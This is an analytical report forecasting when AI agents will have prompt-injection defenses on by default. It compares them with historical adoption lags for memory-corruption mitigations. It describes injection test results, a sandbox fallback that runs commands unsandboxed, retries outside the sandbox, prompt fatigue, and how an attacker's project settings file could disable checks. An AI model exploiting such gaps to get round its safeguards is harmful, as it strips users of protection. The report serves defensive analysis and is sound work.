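One such test compared models with their surrounding checks on and off. Anthropic commissioned an outside tester, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using the versions current in July 2026. In Claude Code, no attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested when an automated check reviewed their actions. With the checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average. In Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 percent of attacks succeeded with automated review and 19.03 percent with full access.

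The comparison between the two companies is somewhat suspect because Anthropic paid for it and the attackers did not adapt their attacks to the models in the test. Comparing each product with its checks on and off is more useful. Turning off the checks made almost no measurable difference to Claude but more than tripled the success rate of attacks against Codex. Users could not have learned this from the settings menu.

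Safeguards that users routinely disable should probably still count as on by default, because the forecast concerns what makers decide to ship. But it matters who else can turn the defense off, and under what conditions. For example, when a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may retry it outside. Depending on the session's settings, the retry may need the user's approval, go to an automated check, or run without any prompt. An administrator can forbid such retries.

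If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, because a component is missing or the computer does not support it, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Automated review in the same product instead denies an action if the server returns no verdict. If a defense can fail to start without notice, users may wrongly believe it is on, so a strict definition of "on by default" should require that the action stops when the defense fails.

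An attacker might even be able to turn the defenses off, because a coding agent reads settings files stored with a project, and the project may come from a stranger. Anthropic deals with this by making Claude Code ignore a project file that would start a session with all checks bypassed.

Confirmation prompts are the hardest case, because they can work as intended and still give little protection. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests. Because nearly all of those requests may be harmless, Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic was planning to use instead blocked 89 percent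 of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so real programmers may be more careful. Still, the decline over a session fits the common complaint that people stop reading prompts. Users seem to read some of them, though, since they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests.

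A prompt that appears in every new installation is on by default, even if few people read it. But it should count for less than a software-enforced rule in a forecast of how well protected users will be.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) is the broadest survey of agents' defenses. It covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. To qualify, an agent had to act with little oversight, handle a range of tasks and be usable without programming skills. These criteria excluded tools made only for coding, but Claude Code is included because people can use it for other tasks.

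Seven experts filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They found:

- defenses against prompt injection for 7 of the 30 agents
- sandboxes or virtual machines for 9, mostly coding tools and browser agents
- limits on the permissions and actions of tools for 8
- no guardrails of any kind for 9.

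Consumer products generally had built-in guardrails. Platforms for businesses to build their own agents, such as Zapier, Salesforce's platform and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offered guardrails as optional modules and published little about built-in protection. Seven of the 13 business platforms described ways to set up guardrails but did not describe any sandboxing.

When a guardrail is an optional module, it is unclear whose default counts. The business that builds the agent can opt in to the guardrail, but a customer who later uses the agent can't switch it on or off and probably can't find out whether it is there. Defaults can also vary within one product. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, an agent that a business creates has a required approval step unless the business chooses otherwise, but agents that start automatically in the background can run without approval. Since the platform owner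 chooses only the starting configuration, it seems fairest to classify a platform by what a business gets if it changes nothing.

The Index does not establish that the other 23 agents lacked a defense against prompt injection. Its entries use "None found" when the team found no public information and "None" when it confirmed that the defense was absent. The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety. It gave all 30 developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 sent substantive comments, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page.

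ChatGPT is an example of the gap. Its entry in the AI Agent Index has "None found" under sandboxing, while OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a later help page, lists sandboxing among ChatGPT's existing protections. Staufer and colleagues themselves describe ChatGPT's agent as working in a hosted virtual computer with a sandboxed terminal, which suggests that OpenAI didn't just add sandboxing after the Index entry was written.

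Agent makers gain customers by advertising their security, which suggests that many of those that don't mention a defense had little to advertise. But some may say nothing because details can help attackers, and large companies often describe security for a whole platform without mentioning the agent.

The figure of 7 in 30, or 23 percent, is best read as a minimum for the share of agents that had some defense against prompt injection. The share that had one on by default could be lower, because a documented defense may be optional.

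### Defaults in December 2026

Several makers have changed their defaults since the Index was compiled. The clearest case is auto mode in Claude Code. A classifier (a second model) reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks, among other actions, those that seem to result from hostile content the agent has read. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an opt-in preview on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in. Current versions start in auto mode on every plan and provider when a person uses them in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

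The default still has exceptions. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law start in manual mode, as do automated runs with no person present. Anyone who had already chosen a different mode keeps it. One could date this default to August or to the later version that extended it to everyone, so forecasters have to specify which customers they mean.

Auto mode also replaced an older default. Claude Code used to ask the user before every file edit and most commands, but new users must now choose that protection. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the change was a good one. Still, the change shows that a maker can remove a default as well as add one, and that a model's judgment may replace a rule enforced by ordinary software.

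Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT has become available to more users but remains opt-in. It restricts outgoing connections so that an injection has fewer ways to send stolen data to an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced it for organizations on the company's enterprise, education and healthcare plans, whose administrators could enable it. In June 2026 it began to reach personal accounts, including free ones (Willison, 2026). OpenAI describes it as "not intended for everyone".

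Lockdown Mode also complicates a count of defended agents, because it protects the user's data partly by disabling ChatGPT's agent mode. It disables deep research too, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. It does not affect network access in Codex.

Agent mode has other protections. When OpenAI launched it in 2025, the agent had to ask for explicit confirmation before any high-impact action, and OpenAI blocked risky actions such as bank transfers by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. OpenAI still lists confirmations among its controls, along with automated scanning for injections.

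OpenAI's newer personal agents, called dots, keep working between conversations. Each has its own computer, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, a dot can also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. The user has to approve the login, but the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). One approval can therefore cover many later actions on the site.

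Meta launched Muse in September 2026 with more of its protection outside the model. Sheasha describes a system designed for the possibility that the agent is under attack. The agent runs in an isolated compartment of a virtual machine and never receives the user's real credentials. It communicates with the outside world only through a component called the Sentinel, and separate classifiers screen for injection attempts.

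In the table, "on" means that the defense is active from the start and that it is unclear whether a user or administrator could turn it off.

| Product | Defense | Default state | Who can change it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in a terminal or VS Code | Auto mode | Opt-out | Users can switch modes, and administrators can disable it | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, on the user's computer | Sandbox for shell commands | Opt-in | Users, and administrators can enforce it | Anthropic |
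| Claude Code, in Anthropic's cloud | Isolated virtual machine | Always on | Nobody, unless an organization hosts the sessions itself | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, in Anthropic's cloud | Limited network access | Opt-out | Whoever configures the cloud environment | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode | Opt-in | Users of eligible accounts, or administrators in managed workspaces | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT's agent mode | Confirmation before consequential actions | On | Uncertain | OpenAI |
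| Dots | Separate computer for each dot | On | Uncertain | OpenAI |
| Dots | Approval before using a saved login | On | The user grants each approval | Xcelcor |
| Muse | Isolated compartment and Sentinel | On | Not the agent, but uncertain for users | Sheasha |

Meta's statement that the agent cannot override the Sentinel applies to an injected model. It does not cover whether the account owner could relax the Sentinel's rules, but that matters less for protection against injection.

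The table covers only three makers, so it doesn't show what share of all agents meet the definition. It omits Codex's own safeguards, Claude's browser agent, Google's Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft Copilot and all open-source frameworks. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in "most Claude apps" for several plans, but it did not list the apps, so it is unclear whether the browser agent is included. Open-source agents probably lag behind, since the four that Pirch and colleagues examined needed a lot of configuration.

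Among the products in the table, isolation is on by default where the maker supplies the computer, as with Muse, dots and Claude Code's cloud sessions. On the user's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox is opt-in, and on Linux the user may have to install other software first. Lockdown Mode, the defense that restricts users most, is also opt-in. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that makers readily turn on defenses that users hardly notice.

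### Three forecast questions

So that the forecasts can be checked later, the three questions below use the same eight agents: Claude Code, Claude's browser agent, ChatGPT's agent mode, Codex, dots, Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Muse. If a maker replaces one of them, its successor takes its place.

The answer to each question is the first date on which more than half of the agents meet a condition. The condition applies to what a new customer on a standard plan gets without changing any settings. Evidence can come from the maker's documentation or a published test of a new installation. An agent with no evidence that it meets the condition counts as failing, which makes the questions easy to settle but will tend to make the dates somewhat late.

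**Model training.** When will more than half of the agents use a default model that its maker says it trained against indirect prompt injection and that passes an outside test? A model passes if an attacker with 15 attempts has at most a 10 percent chance of succeeding in a given scenario. The test must use attacks collected within the previous year.

By Gray Swan's estimates, GPT-6 Astra would meet the 10 percent limit and GPT-5.6 Sol would not. The question is therefore how soon ordinary agents will resist prompt injection as well as a leading model of September 2026. Without a threshold, the question would be nearly trivial, because an agent could qualify with very little training. The 10 percent limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a persistent attacker could still succeed against a model that meets it.

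**Containment.** When will more than half of the agents that can run code or commands run them only inside a boundary that limits access to both files and the network? The operating system or a virtual machine must enforce the boundary, and the command must not run if the boundary cannot start. Prompts and classifiers do not count as boundaries. An agent that works both in the cloud and on the user's computer must meet these conditions in both places.

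Muse appears to qualify. Claude Code's cloud sessions are isolated, but it does not qualify because its local sandbox is off by default and commands still run if the sandbox fails to start. The count excludes agents that cannot run code.

**Data-flow control.** When will more than half of the agents use ordinary software to track whether untrusted content has influenced an action, and block the action or ask for approval on that basis? The control must cover at least sending messages, uploading files and making payments. A system such as CaMeL or FIDES would qualify. A rule that asks for approval before every payment would not, because it ignores where the payment details came from. Lockdown Mode would not qualify either, because it restricts where data can go regardless of its source.

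Some current features come close. Anthropic says that when Claude Code fetches a web page, a separate model call usually reads the page and passes only the answer to the main model. This resembles Willison's dual LLM pattern, except that the main model reads the answer, so an injection that survives into the answer could still affect what the agent does next. Claude Code's classifier looks for actions that hostile content seems to have caused, but it fails the requirement for ordinary software because it relies on a model's judgment. Muse's Sentinel is in the right place to enforce such a rule, and would qualify if it decided what to let through partly by where the data came from.

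## How long memory-corruption mitigations took to become default

Each adoption lag below starts in the year somebody published a design that a platform owner could have used. It ends in the year a new installation first applied the mitigation to most of the system's own programs, even if other companies' programs had to opt in. By that rule, DEP was default in Windows XP, although it left most other software unprotected. The lags are differences between calendar years, so any of them could be off by almost a year.

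### Stack canaries

*Memory Errors*, by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, reports that the StackGuard team announced its canaries in December 1997 and proposed the design in January 1998. It also gives January 1999 as a release date, but the team's conference paper dates from 1998.

StackGuard was a change to a compiler, so it protected only programs that somebody recompiled with it. From 2001 Hiroaki Etoh developed ProPolice, an improved version that also rearranges a function's data to keep overflows away from its pointers. The developers of OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, adopted ProPolice. De Raadt's *recent security changes in openbsd* (2003) announced this in January 2003, and the release followed in May. That release, version 3.3, came five years after StackGuard and was, by OpenBSD's own account, the first operating system to turn canaries on throughout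 the system by default.

Microsoft wrote its own version, a compiler option called /GS, and released it with Visual C++ 2002. Sources disagree about when the option became the default. *Memory Corruption Mitigations and Their Implementation Progress in Third-Party Windows Applications* (Cevik, 2012), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the 2003 version. Microsoft's *security improvements to the whidbey compiler* describes the change as coming in Whidbey, the code name for Visual Studio 2005, and is the better evidence because a member of the compiler team wrote it.

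Windows itself had canaries before then. According to the same post, Microsoft was already compiling all its software with /GS and would use the improved compiler for the next service pack of Windows XP. That was Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, so the lag for Windows was at most six years.

GCC, the standard Linux compiler, included ProPolice from version 4.1. Ubuntu, a major Linux distribution, turned it on in version 6.10, according to Ubuntu's *CompilerFlags*. That version came out in October 2006, eight years after StackGuard. Android included canaries in version 1.5, according to Google's list of Android security enhancements. That version came out in 2009, 11 years after StackGuard.

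### Non-executable memory

Alexander Peslyak, known as Solar Designer, released a patch in 1997 that stopped Linux from running code on the stack. *ASLR*, a history on isopenbsdsecu.re, a website critical of OpenBSD, dates the patch to July 1998. That must refer to a later version, because Solar Designer published a way around his patch in 1997.

Sun's Solaris system gained a system-wide setting for a non-executable stack in July 1997, according to *Exploitation Mitigations* (2023), a list of mitigations by product and version from the security company NCC Group. Administrators could choose this setting, but it was not the default. In 2000, PaX, a set of security patches for Linux, extended the idea from the stack to all memory that holds data.

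OpenBSD was again early to adopt the default, with version 3.3 in May 2003, but only on four processor families. On ordinary PCs, it could protect the stack but not the rest of a program's data, because those processors could not mark individual blocks of memory as non-executable. The first default therefore came after six years, but on an operating system that few people used and on processors that even fewer people had.

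AMD and then Intel added the missing feature to their processors. Windows XP Service Pack 2 and version 2.6.8 of the Linux kernel both supported it in 2004, a lag of seven years. At about the same time, the Linux distributor Red Hat introduced ExecShield, which gave much of the same protection on older processors. Android followed in version 2.3 at the end of 2010, after 13 years.

These lags should arguably be measured from PaX in 2000, because DEP protects all data and not just the stack. That would shorten each lag by three years. Dating CaMeL involves the same choice of starting point.

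### ASLR

PaX also introduced ASLR, in July 2001. ASLR spread faster than any other mitigation in the record. PaX's developers called it a stopgap, according to SSTIC's *20 Years of PaX* (2012), and one of them later complained that it had survived only because nobody had deployed proper defenses against the remaining attacks.

OpenBSD began shifting the stack by a random amount in February 2002, and version 3.4 added random locations for libraries in November 2003. The project describes 3.4 as the first "widely used" operating system with ASLR by default. Critics at isopenbsdsecu.re call this claim dubious, because two security-focused Linux distributions, Gentoo Hardened and Adamantix, may have had as many users. They also argue that OpenBSD's version is not full ASLR, because it keeps some parts of a program at fixed distances from one another.

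OpenBSD's documentation doesn't show which project had more users, but the dispute hardly affects the forecast. PaX released ASLR in 2001, so the lag to the first default must be zero to two years, and all three candidates were niche systems. The table below uses two years.

The Linux kernel turned ASLR on by default in version 2.6.12 in 2005, four years after the technique was introduced. Red Hat's ExecShield had randomized some addresses earlier. Windows Vista reached consumers in January 2007, after six years. *Windows ISV Software Security Defenses* (Howard, Miller and colleagues, 2010) explains that Vista randomized its own system files by default, but programs from other companies had to opt in.

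A program opts in to the mitigation through its linker, the tool that assembles compiled code into a finished file. Cevik writes in his main text that Visual Studio's linker has opted programs in by default since the 2008 version, but his appendix gives the 2010 version.

Both dates have some basis. Fan (2009), a Microsoft developer, wrote in */DYNAMICBASE and /NXCOMPAT* that the project wizard in Visual Studio 2008 turned ASLR on for new programs. But when a developer brought in a project that predated the option, Visual Studio turned it off. The linker also generally left ASLR off if the developer had chosen no setting, except for programs that required Vista. Microsoft planned to reverse this in 2010, and Howard and colleagues confirm that it did. The better date is 2010, nine years after PaX, because until then most existing programs still needed a developer to opt in.

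Android adopted ASLR later, in version 4.0 in 2011, a lag of ten years. In *ASLR in Android Ice Cream Sandwich 4.0*, Oberheide (2012) found ASLR "almost non-existent" in Android 2.x. Most phones use Arm processors, and Linux had no real ASLR for them until a developer contributed it in June 2010.

FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD, did not turn ASLR on by default until 2023, 22 years after the technique was introduced. A mitigation can therefore be standard on the largest platforms and still be off by default on a smaller, well-regarded one.

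### Position-independent programs

Early ASLR on Linux could move the stack and libraries but not the program's own code, because compilers normally produced programs that could run only at one fixed address. Red Hat already supported position-independent programs, which can run at any address, in 2004 as part of ExecShield.

OpenBSD's developers wrote their version in 2008 and made it the default in August 2012, for a release in 2013. On Ubuntu and Debian, each package's maintainer still had to enable it in 2014, according to the developer blog codeblog (2014). By then 91.5 percent of Ubuntu's packages had some other kind of hardening, so Ubuntu could already apply mitigations across its software but had not made this one the default.

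Ubuntu did not make position-independent programs the default earlier because they ran more slowly on older 32-bit processors, as its *Default compiler and linker flags* explains. It made them the default on three types of 64-bit processor in October 2016 and on all processors a year later. The lag was 12 years, or 15 if we count from PaX and treat these programs as the completion of ASLR. The four-year figure for ASLR on Linux therefore applies to a partial version of the defense.

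Google lists "support" for position-independent programs in Android 4.1. *Exploit Mitigations in Android Jelly Bean 4.1* (Oberheide, July 2012) describes that release. Support alone doesn't show that it was the default, so the table gives no date for phones.

### Control-flow integrity

Abadi and colleagues published the first practical scheme for control-flow integrity in 2005. Ten years later, Microsoft added Control Flow Guard to Windows 8.1 and Windows 10. In 2018 it stopped paying researchers who found ways around Control Flow Guard, so this default was not a strong one. Most of the dates after 2005 come from isopenbsdsecu.re's *Control-flow integrity*.

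Android used control-flow integrity for a few components in 2017, and version 9 extended it to more components in 2018, including the media and Bluetooth code. In the same year Apple released the A12 chip, which supports pointer authentication. The processor adds a cryptographic signature to return addresses and other code pointers and checks it before using them. Apple turned this on by default in iPhones with the chip, 13 years after the original paper on control-flow integrity.

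People disagree about whether Linux has such a default. In 2023 Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's leader, said in a talk that the newest hardware protections for control flow "aren't really deployed yet". His critics replied that Ubuntu used Intel's version by default. Ubuntu's documentation supports de Raadt. Since version 19.10, Ubuntu's compiler has inserted the instructions that Intel's hardware needs, but they have no effect until the operating system enforces the check.

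The Linux kernel began enforcing a version of it on its own code in 2023. For ordinary programs, Ubuntu's list of protections still included only the inserted instructions in March 2024, so the lag on Linux was at least 19 years and had not ended.

OpenBSD went further in 2023 and required the check for every program unless its developer opted out. De Raadt contrasted this with Linux, where a single unmarked component can silently disable enforcement for the whole program.

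### Shadow stacks

A shadow stack stores a second copy of each return address where an overflow cannot easily reach it. Stack Shield implemented one in software in 1999. When a function finished, Stack Shield compared the two copies and stopped the program if they differed.

Intel later built the idea into its processors. Windows supported the hardware by March 2020, but developers had to opt in with a compiler option. Google opted in for Chrome on Windows in version 90. Linux added support for ordinary programs only in 2023. Android 10 had a software version by 2019, but only in its Bluetooth code and parts of the kernel.

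Shadow stacks were still opt-in or partial 21 years after Stack Shield. That gap somewhat overstates platform owners' reluctance, because hardware support came much later than the idea. Apple may also have had little need for a shadow stack, since pointer authentication already protects return addresses.

### Memory tagging

Oracle introduced memory tagging for its SPARC servers in April 2015. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published its own version in 2018. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arm's version works. Each 16-byte piece of memory has one of 16 tags, which the system picks at random when a program requests the memory. If a bug later sends a pointer to the wrong place, the pointer's tag will differ from the memory's tag 15 times out of 16.

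By January 2026, memory tagging was available on Google's Pixel 8 and 9 phones, Ampere's server processors, and Apple's iPhone 17 and M5 laptop. It was off by default on the Pixel and Ampere machines that Noh and colleagues tested, so they had to turn it on in a setting. Windows had no default tagging either.

Apple introduced its version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, in 2025. Noh and colleagues show that Apple's devices support tagging, but not that Apple's software uses it from the start, so the 2025 date in the table is provisional. Using that date, the lag is ten years from Oracle's design, or seven from Arm's.

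### The lags compared

In the table, the number in parentheses is the lag in years. A plus sign marks a censored lag, for which only the minimum is known. The last column gives the time until at least two of Windows, Linux and phones had the mitigation on by default. This column is the closest match to the forecast questions in the previous section, which are about when more than half of eight agents will have a defense.

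| Mitigation | First public design | First default in any system | Windows | Linux | Phones | Two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 1998 | 2003, OpenBSD (5) | 2004 (6) | 2006 (8) | 2009, Android (11) | 8 |
| Non-executable memory | 1997 | 2003, OpenBSD (6) | 2004 (7) | 2004 (7) | 2010, Android (13) | 7 |
| ASLR | 2001 | 2003, OpenBSD (2) | 2007 (6) | 2005 (4) | 2011, Android (10) | 6 |
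| Position-independent programs | 2004 | 2013, OpenBSD (9) | Not applicable | 2016 (12) | Unclear | Not applicable |
| Control-flow integrity | 2005 | 2015, Windows (10) | 2015 (10) | None (19+) | 2018, Apple (13) | 13 |
| Memory tagging | 2015 | 2025, Apple (10) | None (11+) | None (11+) | 2025, Apple (10) | 11+ |
| Shadow stacks | 1999 | None (21+) | None (21+) | None (21+) | None (21+) | 21+ |

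On Windows, the four completed lags are 6, 6, 7 and 10 years, so the median is the average of the middle two, 6.5 years. Adding the two censored lags, 11+ and 21+ years, raises the median to (7 + 10) / 2 = 8.5 years. This median is exact even though the censored lags have no end date, because both are longer than 10 years.

| Interval | Completed lags, in years | Median | Range | Median with censored lags |
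|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the first default in any system | 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 10 | 7.5 | 2–10 | 9 |
| To Windows | 6, 6, 7, 10 | 6.5 | 6–10 | 8.5 |
| To Linux | 4, 7, 8, 12 | 7.5 | 4–12 | Between 11 and 12 |
| To phones | 10, 10, 11, 13, 13 | 11 | 10–13 | 12 |
| To two of the three | 6, 7, 8, 13 | 7.5 | 6–13 | Between 9.5 and 10.5 |

The medians are fairly stable when one disputed date changes, even with so few mitigations. Counting non-executable memory from 2000 would lower the median for completed Windows lags from 6.5 to 6 years. If Apple's memory tagging turned out not to be on by default, the median time to the first default, including censored lags, would still be 9 years.

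The definition of default matters more. For Windows programs from companies other than Microsoft, the relevant defaults are those in Microsoft's developer tools, which enabled canaries by default in 2005 and DEP and ASLR in 2010. By that measure, the lags are 7 years for canaries, 13 for DEP and 9 for ASLR, instead of 6, 7 and 6.

Another Windows mitigation, SEHOP, became default on servers nine years before it did on ordinary PCs. It protects the list of routines that a program runs after an error, which attackers had learned to overwrite. Matt Miller proposed it in 2006, and Microsoft turned it on by default in Windows Server 2008. The versions of Windows for ordinary PCs also included it from 2008, but Microsoft left it off because of compatibility problems until a Windows 10 update in 2017, 11 years after Miller's proposal.

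The lags are longest for phones, partly because the first Android phone went on sale in 2008, ten years after canaries were introduced in 1998. Counted from 2008, Android adopted canaries after one year, non-executable memory after two and ASLR after three.

This second way of counting may be the better guide for new agent products, because a platform owner who starts late can adopt defenses that others have already built and tested. However, the three defenses that Android adopted quickly were already mature and widely used on PCs, which is not yet true of a design like CaMeL.

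### Defenses that never became default

Almost every mitigation in the table is included because it eventually succeeded somewhere. Researchers also proposed many that did not. The most thorough of these is full bounds checking for C, in which the program checks every memory access against the limits of the object it is meant to use. It would stop the overflow in the first section before any byte was written outside the reserved space.

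Cevik describes several more. None of those below is on by default for ordinary programs in any major operating system.

| Defense | How it works | Published | Minimum lag by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bounds checking for C | Checks every memory access against the limits of its object | 1990s | 27 years |
| Program shepherding | Monitors a program's jumps as it runs | 2002 | 24 years |
| PointGuard | Keeps pointers encrypted while they are in memory | 2003 | 23 years |
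| Instruction set randomization | Gives each program its own secret encoding of machine instructions | 2003 | 23 years |
| Taint tracking | Marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through the program | 2004 | 22 years |
| Data space randomization | Encrypts all of a program's data, not just its pointers | 2008 | 18 years |

Some of the researchers who developed StackGuard also developed PointGuard, but their track record did not guarantee its adoption. Taint tracking is the mitigation most similar to the data-flow control in CaMeL and FIDES. It stops the program if untrusted data determines which address the program uses. According to Cevik, most versions either raised too many false alarms and slowed programs too much, or needed special hardware.

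Leaving out these six failures makes adoption look much faster than it was. The median time to a first default is 7.5 years for the six mitigations in the main table that became default in some system, 9 years with shadow stacks added, and at least 18 years with the six failures also included. The last median is the seventh-shortest lag of 13. Only six defenses became default, all within ten years, and the other seven still have not after at least 18 years.

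The last figure is too pessimistic for some purposes. Researchers publish many designs that nobody expects to ship, and adding enough of them would push the median up without limit. A less demanding design can also replace a failed one and do part of the same job. Since 2008, Ubuntu has compiled programs by default with checks on buffer lengths in certain common library functions. Android 10 added bounds checks to its Bluetooth code and 11 media components. Both measures block some of the attacks that full bounds checking would block.

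A forecast for a particular design, such as CaMeL, should therefore count every comparable proposal, including those that failed. Fewer than half of the 13 here became default anywhere. A forecast for a whole category, such as any software that tracks untrusted data, is better based on a narrower set, because only one design in the category has to succeed.

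## Uptake by software makers who did not own the platform

DEP and ASLR in Windows at first protected mostly Microsoft's own programs, and developers at other companies had to opt in. Years after Microsoft's own software had adopted both, researchers surveyed popular programs and found that many still did not fully use them. Linux-based devices and virtual reality headsets also lacked some of these protections, although their makers could have taken them from Linux or Android.

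### Windows programs from other companies

On 1 July 2010, the Danish security company Secunia published an early count of popular programs using the Windows defenses DEP and ASLR, according to Prince (2010) in *Third-Party Windows Apps Not Using Microsoft Security Features, Researchers Find*. The count covered 16 programs from companies other than Microsoft. Secunia chose them using data from its own patching tool, according to The Register's *Popular apps don't bother with Windows defences*. Half of the programs used neither defense, though Windows had offered DEP for almost six years. Krebs on Security lists the eight as Java, QuickTime, Foxit Reader, Picasa, OpenOffice.org, RealPlayer, VLC and Winamp.

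Opting in took little work, but developers often got it wrong. They could mark a program as compatible with DEP, but on versions of Windows before Vista the program also had to call a Windows function. Secunia concluded that this extra call confused almost all vendors, according to TaoSecurity's *Secunia Survey of DEP and ASLR* (2010). Mozilla, for example, marked its Firefox browser in June 2008 but did not add the call until July 2009. When Secunia tested Firefox, ten of its libraries still had fixed addresses, so its ASLR was incomplete.

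Secunia's sample may have overstated how widely the industry used these defenses. Thomas Kristensen, its chief technology officer, argued that big vendors who often receive vulnerability reports had the most reason to use them. He feared that companies outside the sample were doing worse, according to iTnews' *Third-party apps failing to use Windows security features*.

The following March, Microsoft (2011) published a larger count, covering 41 popular programs from other companies, in its *SDL Progress Report*. Of these, 71 percent fully used DEP, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Blames Poor Development Practices For Security Risks* (2011). Only 34 percent fully used ASLR, while 46 percent used it partially and 20 percent did not use it at all, according to Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP*.

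Microsoft's report called the adoption of ASLR "very slow", but Jeff Jones, a director at the company, told Dark Reading he was "pleasantly surprised" to see 80 percent of programs using ASLR at least partially (*Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's DEP*).

The report's description is more accurate, because partial ASLR can provide very little protection. An attacker may need only one library at a predictable address. Every browser in Microsoft's survey fully used ASLR, but only 30 percent of browser plug-ins did. Plug-ins run inside the browser, so one without ASLR could remove the protection even if the browser's developers had done everything right. Microsoft (2014) later described how an old version of Java loaded a library without ASLR into the browser, which made Java a very popular way for attackers to get around the defense.

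Some companies left the defenses out deliberately. Only 20 percent of the security products in Microsoft's survey fully used ASLR. When Krebs on Security (2010) asked antivirus makers about this, one company's representative said that DEP and ASLR might suit "more basic applications" but were insufficient for an antivirus product. Symantec said that Norton Internet Security 2010 supported DEP, but Krebs checked and found it was not enabled.

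### Compiler defaults and developer action

In 2012, Cevik examined in more detail the files inside 45 popular programs, five in each of nine categories such as browsers, media players and antivirus software. Cevik used 32-bit versions because 64-bit Windows applied several of the mitigations automatically. The programs contained 8,012 files, of which 7,049 were relevant, and different mitigations applied to different subsets of these.

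The table includes two mitigations that this report has not yet described. SafeSEH makes Windows run only the error-handling routines on a list stored in the program. The heap setting stops a program when Windows detects corruption in the heap, the memory the program requests as it runs.

| Mitigation | How a program got it | Share of eligible files | Programs with full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
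| Stack canaries | Compiler default | 93% of 4,463 | 4 of 45 |
| SafeSEH | Default in Microsoft's tools | 91% of 4,463 | 5 of 45 |
| Pointer encoding | Call to a Windows function | 78% of 4,895 | Not reported |
| ASLR | Linker option, default from 2010 | 76% of 7,049 | 4 of 45 |
| DEP | Linker option, default from 2010, or a call | 65% of 564 | 9 of 45 |
| Heap setting | Call to a Windows function | 2.6% of 4,895 | Not reported |
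| SEHOP | Entry in the Windows registry | Not applicable | 2 of 45 |

Canaries and SafeSEH reached more than 90 percent of eligible files, and developers got both by using a recent version of Microsoft's tools. Canaries were present in 97 percent of the 2,919 files built with the 2008 and 2010 versions of Visual Studio, but in none of the 113 files built with Visual Studio 6, which dates from 1998.

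The heap setting and SEHOP both needed extra work from developers, and few did it. The 2.6 percent figure understates how common the heap setting was, because a request from one file applies the setting to the whole running program. Even so, 24 of the 45 programs had no file that requested it.

Age may explain part of the difference, since the heap setting and SEHOP were also the newest mitigations in the table, and Cevik found that older ones were generally more common. DEP was about as old as SafeSEH, but Microsoft's linker did not turn it on by default until 2010, and it was present in a smaller share of the files it applied to than SafeSEH was. This suggests that defaults mattered as well as age, though the comparison is rough because Cevik checked DEP only in files that a user can run directly.

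Pointer encoding seems to be an exception. It scrambles stored code addresses with a random value, so an attacker who overwrites one cannot easily choose where the program will jump. Cevik found its popularity surprising because developers had to call a Windows function to use it.

Microsoft's tools probably supplied many of these calls. Programs written in C and C++ rely on a runtime library, a set of ready-made functions that comes with the compiler. The 2008 version of Microsoft's library had its own functions for encoding and decoding pointers, according to a patch on WineHQ, the site of a project that reimplements Windows functions. Cevik counted any file that contained the names of the relevant Windows functions, so the count would have included programs that had them only through built-in library code. If this explanation is right, the 78 percent mostly measures how widely the library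 spread and is weak evidence of how many developers protected their own pointers.

### Shares of files and shares of programs

These surveys cannot reliably be combined into one adoption curve for ASLR, because they used different samples and a share of files is not comparable to a share of programs. Microsoft found full use in 34 percent of programs in 2011. In 2012, Cevik found ASLR in 76 percent of files, but only 4 of the 45 programs surveyed, or 9 percent, used it in every file. A combined curve would more than double in about a year using Cevik's first figure, or fall by almost three-quarters using the second. Neither change is likely to have happened.

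The share of files with canaries can be much higher than the share of programs with canaries in every file. If each file independently had a 93 percent chance of having canaries, a program with 20 files would have a 23 percent chance (0.93²⁰) of having them in every file. Cevik's programs averaged about 99 eligible files, and for a program of that size the chance would be below 0.1 percent. In fact, 9 percent of the programs had canaries in every file, presumably because unprotected files were concentrated in certain programs.

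Such gaps exist partly because few companies write everything they ship. In Cevik's sample, 34 of the 45 programs contained files from more than one vendor, including browser toolbars that came with the installer. A developer who turned on every option could still ship another company's unprotected library.

The share of files better measures how far a tool's default has spread, while the share of fully protected programs is closer to what an attacker faces. A forecaster can use either, but needs repeated measurements of the same kind to draw a curve, which these three surveys don't provide.

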